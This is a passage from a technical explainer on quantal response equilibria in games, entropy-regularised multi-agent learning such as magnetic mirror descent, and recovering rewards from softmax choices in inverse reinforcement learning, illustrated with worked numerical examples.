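$$U_i(\pi)=\sum_a \pi_i(a)\,u_i(a,\pi_{-i})+\alpha H(\pi_i)$$

We can prove this by holding the other players' strategies fixed. The payoffs u<sub>i</sub>(a, π<sub>−i</sub>) are then constants, and player i faces the single-decision entropy problem, whose only solution is the softmax policy with λ = 1/α. In a Nash equilibrium of the modified game, every player solves this problem, so every strategy satisfies the QRE formula. Conversely, if every strategy satisfies the formula, each player is solving its own problem and can't gain by deviating.

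Adding a term that only the other players control to a player's payoff doesn't change the equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, for instance, we can subtract the opponent's entropy bonus from each player's payoff so that the game with entropy bonuses is also zero-sum. This leaves the equilibrium of a one-shot game unchanged because neither player can influence the opponent's entropy.

The limit on how much reward a single softmax agent loses also applies in games. Player i's strategy maximises payoff plus entropy bonus, so switching strategies can raise the player's ordinary payoff by at most αH(π<sub>i</sub>), which is at most (log n)/λ for a player with n actions. A set of strategies is an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium if no player can gain more than ε by deviating, so an algorithm can find one by solving for a QRE at high precision λ. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum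 Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) uses QRE as an intermediate target in this way.

### The path to Nash in a zero-sum game

The example's only Nash equilibrium is p = q = 0.4, where each player is indifferent between the two actions. The QRE approaches it as λ grows. The last column is the sum of what each player could gain in ordinary payoff by switching alone to a best response.

| λ | p | q | Total possible gain |
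|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.517 | 0.427 | 0.316 |
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.391 | 0.195 |
| 5 | 0.418 | 0.387 | 0.063 |
| 20 | 0.404 | 0.396 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 0.401 | 0.399 | 0.003 |

The path is curved. Against an even mix, the row player's first action is better by 0.5, so p initially rises, away from its Nash value. p falls once the column player has moved far enough towards the second action. Meanwhile, q drops below 0.4 and then rises back towards it. At any finite λ, a logit player who picks an action less than half the time must see it as slightly worse than the alternative, so the players can't be indifferent at 0.4.

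There is only one QRE at each λ, and this is true of every zero-sum game. Let f(x, y) be the row player's payoff in the zero-sum version of the modified game, and suppose that (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria. The row player maximises f and the column player minimises it, so

$$f(x,y)\ge f(x',y)\ge f(x',y')\ge f(x,y')\ge f(x,y)$$

The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal. In particular, x′ does as well against y as x does. But the softmax response to y is unique, so x′ = x, and the same argument gives y′ = y.

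### Three equilibria in a coordination game

Now let both players receive 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. The first action's advantage is 2q − 1 for one player and 2p − 1 for the other. Each player's response rises with the other's probability, which rules out p ≠ q. If p were larger, the second player would have the stronger reason to choose the first action, so q would have to be larger than p. With p = q, the QRE condition becomes

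$$2p-1=\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\lambda(2p-1)}{2}\Big)$$

The value p = 0.5 always solves the equation. The right-hand side has slope λ/2 there and flattens further out, so the two sides are equal at other values of p only if λ is above 2.

| λ | Equilibrium values of p |
|---|---|
| 2 or less | 0.5 |
| 2.1 | 0.315, 0.5, 0.685 |
| 3 | 0.071, 0.5, 0.929 |
| 5 | 0.007, 0.5, 0.993 |

The equilibrium is no longer unique, even though each player's own problem still has a unique solution. Suppose both players move from 0.5 to (1 + m)/2 for some small m. Their chance of matching rises by m²/2, while their combined entropy falls by about m². The sum of the shared payoff and both entropy bonuses therefore rises if α is below 1/2, or equivalently if λ is above 2. Neither player would gain by moving alone, so the even mix remains an equilibrium, but the pair can now gain by moving together. In a zero-sum game,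 players can't gain together in this way because one player's gain in payoff is the other's loss.

### What annealing selects

Annealing starts at a low λ, where the QRE is unique, and follows that equilibrium as λ rises. In the zero-sum example, this leads to the Nash equilibrium. In the coordination game, the path splits at λ = 2. Agents that keep choosing each action with probability exactly 0.5 reach the mixed Nash equilibrium, where they match half the time, but any small asymmetry sends them towards one of the two pure Nash equilibria.

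Unequal payoffs can determine which convention the agents reach. If matching on the first action gives each player a payoff of 1 and matching on the second gives 2, only one QRE exists below λ = 3.11, and it favours the second action. At λ = 3, each player picks that action 99.7% of the time, so agents that raise λ slowly end up with the better convention. But if they begin at λ = 5, each choosing the first action 90% of the time, they stay with the worse one, because the logit response to a player who chooses the first action 90% of the time is to choose it 97% of the time.

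Annealing can also lead to the worse equilibrium. In a stag hunt, hunting stag yields 4 if both players do it and 0 otherwise, while hunting hare always yields 3. At λ = 0 both players choose at random, so stag yields 2 on average and hare 3. As λ rises, play therefore moves toward hare, although both players would be better off if they both hunted stag. Garrido-Merchán lists this tendency toward the safer equilibrium as one of the failures of noisy independent learning.

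Small errors in payoffs can also reverse the chosen policy. Gonzales and colleagues consider a coordination game in which matching pays 1 on the first action and k on the second. The usual rules for selecting a Nash equilibrium switch from the first action to the second when k passes 1. Entropy removes this jump only at low precision. At λ = 1, raising k from 0.99 to 1.01 lowers p, the probability of the first action, from 0.5025 to 0.4975. At λ = 3, the same change makes the equilibrium that annealing reaches jump from about p = 0.93 to about p = 0.07.

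Gonzales and colleagues aim for a different equilibrium, in which players are also averse to risk. Nash equilibrium is only its limit, reached when players are perfectly rational and indifferent to risk. With one standard measure of risk, a player with risk aversion τ minimises

$$\frac1\tau\log\Big(\sum_b \pi_{-i}(b)\,e^{-\tau u_i(\pi_i,b)}\Big)-\frac1\lambda H(\pi_i)$$

where b runs over the opponent's actions. In the game that pays 1 for any match, setting the derivative to zero shows that the player makes a logit response to a pessimistic belief. The log odds of the opponent's first action fall by τ(2p − 1), so a player who leans towards an action acts as if the opponent were less likely to match it. At λ = 3 and τ = 1 the two outer equilibria disappear and only p = 0.5 remains. But the players then match half the time, compared with 87% in the equilibria that they lost.

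At λ = 5 and τ = 1, there are again three equilibria, at 0.008, 0.5 and 0.992. Risk aversion thus widens the range of λ with a unique equilibrium but does not guarantee uniqueness. Gonzales and colleagues call their equilibrium unique by construction in one place but require sufficient regularity in another, and the coordination game shows that this condition is necessary. In their experiments, the resulting agents did about as well as Nash-based agents when playing with their training partners, and were much more robust with unfamiliar partners.

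### When responses keep cycling

A unique equilibrium may still be hard to reach. In the zero-sum example, suppose both players repeatedly switch to the logit response to each other's last strategy. Near the equilibrium, a small change in q changes the next p by 5λp(1 − p) times that amount, and a small change in p changes the next q by −5λq(1 − q) times that amount. Deviations from the equilibrium shrink only if the product of these two factors is between −1 and 1, which requires λ below about 0.82.

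At λ = 5, players who start from an even mix move to p = 0.924 and q = 0.076. Both soon jump between nearly pure strategies in a four-step cycle, because each overreacts to a strategy that the other is about to abandon.

Smaller steps fix this. If each player moves only a fraction s of the way to the new response, and K is the size of the product above, errors near the equilibrium shrink when

$$s<\frac{2}{1+K}$$

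At λ = 1, K is 1.49 and the QRE is locally stable for any s below 0.80. At λ = 5, K is 36 and s must be below 0.054. Garrido-Merchán's statement that the QRE in this game is locally stable at each λ is therefore correct when the agents adjust slowly, but not when they respond fully at each step (s = 1).

When λ is above 2, the middle equilibrium of the coordination game is unstable at any step size. If both players become slightly more likely to choose the first action, each responds by choosing it with even higher probability, so even small steps lead away from 0.5.

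The economist Olivier Compte proposed in 2025 that experience reduces people's errors only until further accuracy would cause this kind of instability in logit dynamics. His theory therefore predicts a QRE rather than eventual convergence to Nash equilibrium.

### Magnetic mirror descent

In 2022, Sokota and colleagues introduced magnetic mirror descent, an algorithm that takes small steps and has a proof of convergence to a QRE in two-player zero-sum games. Let q<sub>t</sub>(a) be the value of action a against the opponent's current policy. Each player updates its policy to

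$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_\pi\;\sum_a\pi(a)q_t(a)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t)$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The α term pulls the policy towards a fixed reference policy ρ, called the magnet. The last term keeps it near the current policy, and a smaller step size η makes this pull stronger. Setting the derivative to zero, as in the single-decision problem, gives

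$$\pi_{t+1}(a)\propto\big[\pi_t(a)\,\rho(a)^{\alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta q_t(a)}\big]^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)}$$

If the policy has stopped changing, π<sub>t+1</sub> and π<sub>t</sub> are the same π. Raising both sides to the power 1 + αη and dividing by π(a) leaves π(a)<sup>αη</sup> ∝ ρ(a)<sup>αη</sup>e<sup>ηq(a)</sup>, so

$$\pi(a)\propto\rho(a)\,e^{q(a)/\alpha}$$

With a uniform magnet, this is the softmax policy. The step size cancels, so it affects how the players reach the equilibrium but not the equilibrium itself.

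The convergence theorem requires a step size η ≤ α/L², where L measures how strongly one player's strategy affects the other's action values. In a one-shot game, L can be the largest absolute payoff. Under this condition, the divergence of the current policies from the QRE shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ηα with every update. In the example, L is 2, so at α = 1 the step size can be as large as 0.25. Players who start from even mixes reach p = 0.488 and q = 0.394 after 20 updates, close to the equilibrium at p = 0.489 and q = 0.391. If they made full responses at the same λ, they would keep cycling.

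Low temperatures slow the algorithm down. At α = 0.2 the largest permitted step is 0.05, and the factor by which each update is guaranteed to reduce the divergence drops from 1.25 to 1.01. Reducing the divergence a hundredfold could then take 463 updates instead of 21. The theorem doesn't cover α = 0, where a closely related method is known to cycle or diverge.

Sokota and colleagues tested the algorithm on four one-shot games taken from positions in the board game Diplomacy, with payoff tables ranging from 4 × 4 to 50 × 50. It converged exponentially fast, as the theorem predicts. They also used four sequential games:

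| Game | Positions where play continues |
|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 54 |
| 2×2 Abrupt Dark Hex | 471 |
| 4-sided Liar's Dice | 8,176 |
| Leduc poker | 9,300 |

For sequential games, the theorem covers a version that works with complete plans. A simpler version applies the update separately at every decision point, and with a uniform magnet it can only converge to an agent quantal response equilibrium (AQRE). It converged in all four games, although Sokota and colleagues had no proof that it would.

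They then used the algorithm to look for Nash equilibria, either by lowering α over time or by slowly moving the magnet towards the current policy. When a moving magnet reaches the policy, ρ equals π, and the resting condition becomes π(a) ∝ π(a)e<sup>q(a)/α</sup>. All actions in use must then have equal value, as in a Nash equilibrium. Both methods performed about as well as counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard algorithm for poker-like games, but worse than an improved version of it.

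In a final experiment, Sokota and colleagues used neural networks in two larger games. They trained a separate agent to exploit each finished policy and recorded that agent's average result, where 1 means it won every game and 0 means it broke even.

| Policy | 3×3 Abrupt Dark Hex | Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| PPO, a common policy-gradient method | 1.00 | 0.90 |
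| Neural fictitious self-play | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Magnetic mirror descent | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The learned policies were trained for 10 million steps. The comparison somewhat favours magnetic mirror descent, because Sokota and colleagues tuned its temperature and step size but left the other two methods at default settings. The figures are lower limits, since a better exploiter might have found more weaknesses.

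### Teams with a shared reward

In a cooperative team, all agents receive the same reward. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Entropy Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, add the entropy bonuses of all the agents to it, so the team maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\sum_i H(\pi_i(\cdot\mid s_t))\Big]$$

Liu and colleagues define a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) as a set of policies from which no agent can raise the shared objective J by changing its policy alone. Their algorithm, HASAC, updates the agents one after another, and each update takes into account the changes that earlier agents have just made. When values are computed exactly, J therefore never falls, and they prove that the policies converge to a QRE. The theorem does not need the zero-sum condition because all the agents are improving the same objective.

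HASAC's policies are softmax in the Q-values, but these Q-values include every agent's future entropy bonuses. In a task with several steps, the equilibrium is therefore the team version of the soft Bellman solution, not AQRE. In a one-shot game, the equilibrium is an ordinary logit QRE, because an agent can't affect its teammates' bonuses.

The theorem guarantees a QRE, but not necessarily the best one. Liu and colleagues tested this in a game with two agents and three actions, where the reward is 5 if both choose A, 10 if both choose B and 20 if both choose C. Each agent initially chose A 60% of the time. The agents settled on A under two methods without the entropy objective and under HASAC at α = 1. Under HASAC at α = 5, they settled on C. They both chose C 91% of the time at α = 10, but only 56% of the time at α = 15.

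The coordination game with payoffs of 1 and 2 shows the same pattern. A higher temperature can remove the poor equilibrium or make it easier to leave, but if the temperature is too high, the agents choose too randomly to benefit fully from the good one. HASAC performed best in 31 of 35 benchmark tasks. In theory it converges to a QRE, though its practical aim is to find joint behaviour with a higher reward.

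### QRE as a means and as an end

Most recent game-playing systems use regularisation to learn strong play, not to find the noisy equilibrium for its own sake. For example, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a system built for Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identities of their pieces. Ataraxos learned by playing against itself, starting with strong regularisation and large updates and reducing both later. Lowering the regularisation too slowly limited its playing strength, while lowering it too fast made its play predictable and often easy to exploit.

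For moves, Ataraxos replaces the plain entropy bonus with a penalty for departing from a reference policy, which picks a movable piece at random and then one of that piece's legal moves. A uniform policy over all moves would favour pieces with many legal moves, such as Scouts, which can cross several squares at once. Before each move in a real game, Ataraxos also takes one step of magnetic mirror descent using fresh estimates of the move values.

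Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Its training cost a few thousand dollars. The same approach set new records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game to which the zero-sum convergence theorem doesn't apply.

Other work also seeks Nash equilibria. *NashPG* (2025) does so by repeatedly refining its regularisation. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) reports that lowering the regularisation or moving the magnet leads to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. It also reports that recent proofs extend this result to policies that choose separately at each decision point, a case for which Sokota and colleagues had only experiments in 2022.

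A fixed temperature can be enough for near-optimal play if it is low. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents by self-play with both an entropy bonus and a penalty on large policy changes. In a small counting game at temperature α = 1, training converged to the quantal response equilibrium (QRE), which was noticeably more random than optimal play. The QRE at α = 0.03 was close to optimal.

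The choice of magnet can affect which equilibrium the QRE approaches as the noise disappears. Suppose the first player in matching pennies has two identical ways to show Heads. Any split of the 50% probability of Heads between them is a Nash equilibrium, but at every temperature the QRE splits the probability of Heads in the same proportions as the magnet does. *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (2026) treats this kind of dependence as a way to control which equilibrium self-play finds.

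*EvoQRE* uses QRE in traffic simulation to reproduce the imperfect decisions of human drivers, so removing the noise would defeat its purpose. On recorded driving data, its predictions of drivers' actions scored 18% better than those of a method that assumes perfectly rational drivers. A user can change λ to make the simulated traffic more or less erratic.

The convergence proof assumes that the game is close to monotone near the equilibrium. Zero-sum games satisfy this condition, but coordination games can violate it at high precision. For example, two cars that meet at a narrow bridge have a coordination problem because either could go first, so a simulator whose drivers make high-precision choices may have several equilibria.

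*EvoQRE* also presents two learning rules as equivalent when they are not. The first moves probability towards actions with above-average values and adds a constant pull towards uniform choice. With options worth 1 and 0 at λ = 1, the probability p of choosing the better option settles where p(1 − p) + (0.5 − p) = 0, which gives p = 0.707 rather than the logit probability of 0.731. Only the second rule, in which the pull depends on the logarithm of each probability, leads to choice probabilities proportional to exp(λQ).

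## Can an agent's rewards be recovered from its softmax choices?

An observer can recover an agent's rewards from its softmax choices only with additional information, such as the reward of one action in every state. From the choices alone, the observer can infer how much better one action is than another in the same state, but not how much of that advantage comes from immediate reward and how much from what follows. Economists who estimate dynamic discrete choice models and computer scientists who work on inverse reinforcement learning face the same problem, because their models give the same choice probabilities.

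### From odds to values

In a single decision, the log odds between two options equal λ times the difference in their payoffs. An agent that chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186 at λ = 1 therefore values A 0.5 more than B and 1 more than C. The payoffs could be 1, 0.5 and 0, or 101, 100.5 and 100. An observer who doesn't know λ learns only the product of λ and the payoff differences, so the calculations below take λ = 1 as known.

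When decisions follow one another, the log odds give differences between Q-values. In the bus engine example at α = 1, the manager's softmax policy is:

| Mileage | Keep | Replace | Log odds of keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.7637 | 0.2363 | 1.173 |
| High | 0.5116 | 0.4884 | 0.046 |

Keeping the engine gives a higher immediate reward than replacing it, by 1.5 at low mileage and 0.7 at high mileage. At both mileages, the log odds of keeping it are smaller than this difference because replacement also raises future rewards. An observer who ignored future rewards would conclude from the log odds that the immediate reward for keeping a high-mileage engine is hardly higher than for replacing it.

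In 1993 the economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed how to separate the two parts without solving the agent's decision problem. Kang sets out a version for an observer who knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the reward of one "anchor" action in every state. Suppose the observer knows that replacement costs 0.5 at either mileage. The softmax policy satisfies α log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Writing out the Q-value of the anchor action a<sub>s</sub> and rearranging gives

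$$V(s)=r(s,a_s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a_s)V(s')-\alpha\log\pi(a_s\mid s)$$

The equation is linear in V, the only unknown. A new engine always starts at low mileage, so V(low) = −0.5 + 0.9V(low) + 1.443, which gives V(low) = 9.428. The equation for high mileage then gives V(high) = 8.702.

Every other reward follows from

$$r(s,a)=V(s)+\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')$$

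The recovered reward for keeping a low-mileage engine is 9.428 − 0.270 − 0.9 × 9.065 = 1.000. For keeping a high-mileage engine, it is 8.702 − 0.670 − 0.9 × 8.702 = 0.200. Both match the true rewards.

### Many rewards, one policy

Without the anchor action, the last formula has no unique answer. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that the observer can put any function v of the state in place of V, and the resulting reward will explain the policy exactly. To see why, put that reward into the soft Bellman equation with v as the value of the next state. The Q-values are then α log π(a | s) + v(s), and their log-sum-exp value is

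$$\alpha\log\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,e^{v(s)/\alpha}=v(s)$$

because the probabilities add up to 1. So v solves the equation, which has only one solution, and the softmax policy for these Q-values is π. Economists had already proved a version of this result for dynamic discrete choice in 2002.

Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards but only n(k − 1) independent probabilities in a policy, which leaves n degrees of freedom. In the bus example, there are four rewards but only two observed probabilities to determine them.

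The table compares the true rewards with two alternatives. One sets v to zero, which makes the reward log π. The other raises v(high) one unit above its true value. All three give the same policy when a low-mileage engine has a 50% chance of becoming high-mileage, but different policies if better parts reduce that chance to 10%.

| | True reward | v = 0 | v(high) one unit higher |
|---|---|---|---|
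| Keep at low mileage | 1.00 | −0.27 | 0.55 |
| Replace at low mileage | −0.50 | −1.44 | −0.50 |
| Keep at high mileage | 0.20 | −0.67 | 0.30 |
| Replace at high mileage | −0.50 | −0.72 | 0.50 |
| Share replaced at high mileage, 50% chance | 48.8% | 48.8% | 48.8% |
| Share replaced at high mileage, 10% chance | 56.0% | 48.8% | 46.0% |

The manager would replace worn engines more often, because a new one would stay in good condition for longer. With log π as the reward, every state has a value of zero, so changing the transition probabilities does not change the predicted behaviour. The last reward wrongly predicts that the manager would replace worn engines less often.

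Any of these rewards is enough to imitate the agent if the environment stays the same. Rawat and Rust warn that the ambiguity matters when conditions change. For example, a self-driving car whose learned reward mixes the driver's preferences with a city's traffic patterns may drive badly in the countryside.

### Information that removes the ambiguity

An anchor action removes the ambiguity only if the observer's assumption about its reward is correct. Kang calls the assumption a normalisation, because it doesn't limit which choice probabilities the model can fit. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a model with a wrong assumption can fit the observed choices perfectly and still give wrong predictions. Both are right. Assuming that replacement has a reward of 0 at both mileages would only add 0.5 to every reward, which changes no choices in a problem that never ends. But the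 last column of the table shows the rewards an observer would infer by assuming that replacement has a reward of −0.5 at low mileage and 0.5 at high mileage.

Some settings have a natural anchor. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people who read fiction in instalments and can stop at any time. The study assumes that stopping has zero reward and leads to no further choices, which makes it possible to separate a reader's enjoyment of the current episode from the wish to see what happens next.

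Cao and colleagues prove that observing the same agent under two different discount factors, or two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities, determines the reward up to an added constant. In the bus example, seeing the manager's choices at both a 50% and a 10% chance of wear would be enough. Using 50% and 49% would also work in principle, but errors in the estimated choice probabilities would distort the rewards about 40 times as much.

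A known deadline can also help recover the rewards if they don't change over time. Suppose the bus company closes after a certain period and its engines are then worthless. In the last period the log odds equal the reward differences, so the manager keeps a low-mileage engine 81.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% one period earlier. From this difference we can infer that entering the last period with a low-mileage engine is worth 0.60 more than entering it with a high-mileage one. Cao and colleagues give general conditions under which such comparisons determine all the rewards, again up to a constant.

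Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning is designed to learn the split between reward and future value from the data. It trains a classifier to distinguish an expert's behaviour from a learning agent's, using a score that combines a reward term with the change in a future-value term. Kang shows that even a perfectly trained classifier recovers only log π. Getting a reward from log π requires further restrictions, including that the reward depends only on the state and that transitions are deterministic, neither of which holds in the bus engine problem.

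### One estimation problem in two fields

Real observers have only a limited number of choices to learn from, and the two fields estimate rewards from them in equivalent ways. Ziebart's method starts from features, measurable quantities such as a route's length or number of turns. It finds the policy with the highest causal entropy among those whose expected feature totals match the observed totals. This is the softmax policy for a reward that is a weighted sum of the features, and the weights θ<sub>k</sub> are the Lagrange multipliers on the matching constraints.

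An economist would instead estimate the weights by maximum likelihood. Without discounting, and apart from chance variation in the transitions, the slope of the log-likelihood at α = 1 is

$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial\theta_k}=\text{observed total of feature }k-\text{expected total of feature }k$$

The gradient of the log-likelihood is zero when the observed and predicted feature totals match, so maximum likelihood and maximum entropy give the same reward weights. With discounting, this holds only if the likelihood also gives less weight to later choices. Economists usually weight all choices equally, so the two estimates can differ in a small sample.

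Both fields first computed these estimates with nested loops. Rust's method and Ziebart's both solve the soft Bellman equation for a trial set of weights, compare the predictions with the data, adjust the weights and repeat. Hotz and Miller's approach avoids most of this work. The average shock to a chosen action depends only on its probability, so once the observer has estimated the choice probabilities, the value of each state is a linear function of the rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities* (Sharma, Kitani and Groeger, 2017) brought this shortcut to machine learning. Its algorithm inverts one matrix at the start and reuses it for every trial reward. On standard navigation tasks, it was up to five times as fast as maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and recovered rewards of similar quality. However, it needs enough demonstrations to estimate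 the choice probabilities well.

### Learning rewards without a model of the transitions

These methods also need the transition probabilities, which are hard to estimate when a state has many variables. Using only the one next state s′ recorded after each action, and choosing Q-values that minimise the squared gap between Q(s, a) and r(s, a) + γV(s′), avoids this step but introduces a bias that more data don't correct. On average, the squared gap is too large by γ² times the variance of V(s′), so minimising it favours Q-values that make V(s′) less variable, even when they are wrong.

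*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* presents an algorithm called GLADIUS that removes this bias. One neural network estimates Q, while another, ζ(s, a), learns to predict V(s′). The average squared error of the best prediction equals the unwanted variance, so the algorithm subtracts it. GLADIUS trains the Q-network to make the observed choices probable and to satisfy the soft Bellman equation at the anchor actions. The estimated reward is Q(s, a) − γζ(s, a).

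The convergence proof assumes that the agent follows a softmax policy, that the anchor rewards are known and that the Q-network can represent the true Q-values. It also assumes that training can adjust the networks' outputs independently at different data points, which holds with high probability for very wide networks. The statistical error in Q then shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of observations.

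The main test is a simulated version of Rust's bus problem. Mileage runs from 1 to 20, the maintenance cost equals the mileage, and the replacement cost is 5. The table shows the average percentage error in the estimated rewards. Rust's method had the advantage of being given the true transition probabilities and the form of the reward. Behavioural cloning only learns to predict the manager's choices.

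| Simulated buses, 100 periods each | Rust's method | GLADIUS | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.62 | 3.44 | 80.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 72.17 |
| 5,000 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 46.45 |

GLADIUS did better than Rust's method, which was given more information, partly because of how the test measured error. More than 99% of the recorded decisions to keep an engine came at mileages of 5 or less, and the average errors weight each mileage by how often it appears in the data. At a mileage of 10, which never occurred in the sample, the true reward was −10. GLADIUS estimated −9.36 and Rust's method −10.12. Accuracy at such high mileages matters for predicting behaviour under a policy that lets engines wear out.

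The algorithm worked well even when the researchers added variables that had no effect on rewards. With 1,000 buses, its error was 1.24% with two such variables and 11.35% with 100. However, the simulated managers followed the softmax policy that the algorithm assumes, so these results don't show how well it would work for people who choose differently.

### Preferences and beliefs

Choices depend on what an agent expects as well as what it wants. Most of the methods above assume rational expectations, meaning the agent's beliefs about transitions match the real probabilities. Rawat and Rust point out that methods without an explicit transition model also make this assumption, because they use the transitions that happened in place of the ones the agent expected.

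Suppose the bus manager has the same rewards as before but believes that a low-mileage engine has a 10% chance of becoming high-mileage, when the real chance is 50%. The manager replaces 56.0% of high-mileage engines. An observer who knows the cost of replacement and assumes the manager's beliefs are correct would infer that keeping a low-mileage engine earns 1.38 instead of 1, mistaking the manager's optimism for a larger reward.

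An observer who already knows the rewards can use the same kind of inference to recover beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players, co-authored by Rust, which assumes that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. The observer can then infer from the direction of the serves how the server thinks each direction affects the chance of winning. The study attributes the players' suboptimal serving to distorted beliefs. Inferring rewards and beliefs together is much harder, because a mistake about one can hide a mistake about the other. The observer then needs restrictions on both, or data from several environments.

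### The wrong model of choice

An observer who knows the transitions, the agent's beliefs and λ can still infer the wrong reward by misunderstanding how the agent values its later choices. Suppose an agent in the stop-or-continue tree follows agent quantal response equilibrium (AQRE) and gets 0.5 for stopping. It values continuing at zero, so its log odds of stopping are 0.5 and it stops 62.2% of the time. An observer who assumes maximum-entropy behaviour thinks the agent values continuing at log 2 = 0.693, and therefore infers a stopping payoff of 0.5 + 0.693 = 1.19.

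More data would only make the observer more confident in this answer. If ten worthless actions followed the coin instead of two, the observer would infer a payoff of 2.80. An assistant that trusted the estimate of 1.19 would stop on the agent's behalf even when continuing led to a certain payoff of 1, twice the true payoff of stopping. An observer can also make the opposite mistake. A maximum-entropy agent stops 45.2% of the time, and an observer who assumes AQRE would infer from this that stopping pays −0.19.

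An early method, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, puts ordinary Q-values into the softmax formula, as if the agent expected to choose perfectly from the next step on. For an agent that follows AQRE and receives a reward of 0.5 for stopping, the table shows what an observer would infer under each assumption.

| Observer's assumption | Continuing leads to the coin and actions worth 0 | Continuing leads to a choice between 1 and 0 |
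|---|---|---|
| AQRE | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Perfect later choices | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Maximum entropy | 1.19 | 1.08 |

### How much do wrong assumptions matter?

People's choices depart from these models. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the relationship between preferences and behaviour is much more complex than any model in common use. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that human data differ observably from data simulated under the standard assumptions, and that no model of behaviour will ever be completely correct. The practical question is whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward.

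Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that the inferred reward can be far from the true one even when the person's behaviour is extremely close to the assumed model. When actions are continuous, they can construct such a person for any set of demonstrations. This person departs from the model only at the exact actions in the data, so one steering angle, for example, is likely while almost identical angles are unlikely. Hong and colleagues argue that real people are unlikely to behave this way.

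They also prove a more encouraging result. Let θ* be the true reward parameters and θ̃ the inferred ones, and let π* and π̃ be the true and assumed policies at the true parameters. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\le\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

where the divergence KL is averaged over the states the person visits. The result requires the logarithm of each choice probability to be a concave function of the reward parameters, with a curvature of at least c. Roughly, this rules out people who come to prefer chocolate as its reward rises and then go back to vanilla as it rises further. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some simple navigation problems violate the condition.

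The stop-or-continue tree meets the condition if the possible stopping payoffs are bounded, but the guarantee can still be weak. In this tree, the divergence between the AQRE agent and the maximum-entropy model is only 0.059, yet the inferred payoff is wrong by 0.69, more than the true payoff. Because the bound applies to the squared error, reducing the divergence to a quarter only halves the largest error the bound allows.

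In experiments with grid navigation and a lunar landing game, Hong and colleagues found that small divergences did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward. They tested simulated biases, such as short-sightedness and false beliefs about how the environment works, as well as a bias estimated from human demonstrations.

These results support softmax as a starting point when nobody knows exactly how a person chooses. Its simple formula also makes it easy to compute. An observer who knows about a particular bias can add it to the model, for example by giving the person a lower discount factor. Some evidence also comes from predicting behaviour under changed incentives, which is a harder test than fitting past choices. Rawat and Rust report that, in the serial fiction study, a model estimated on a control group accurately predicted how a treatment group's behaviour would change in a field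 experiment.
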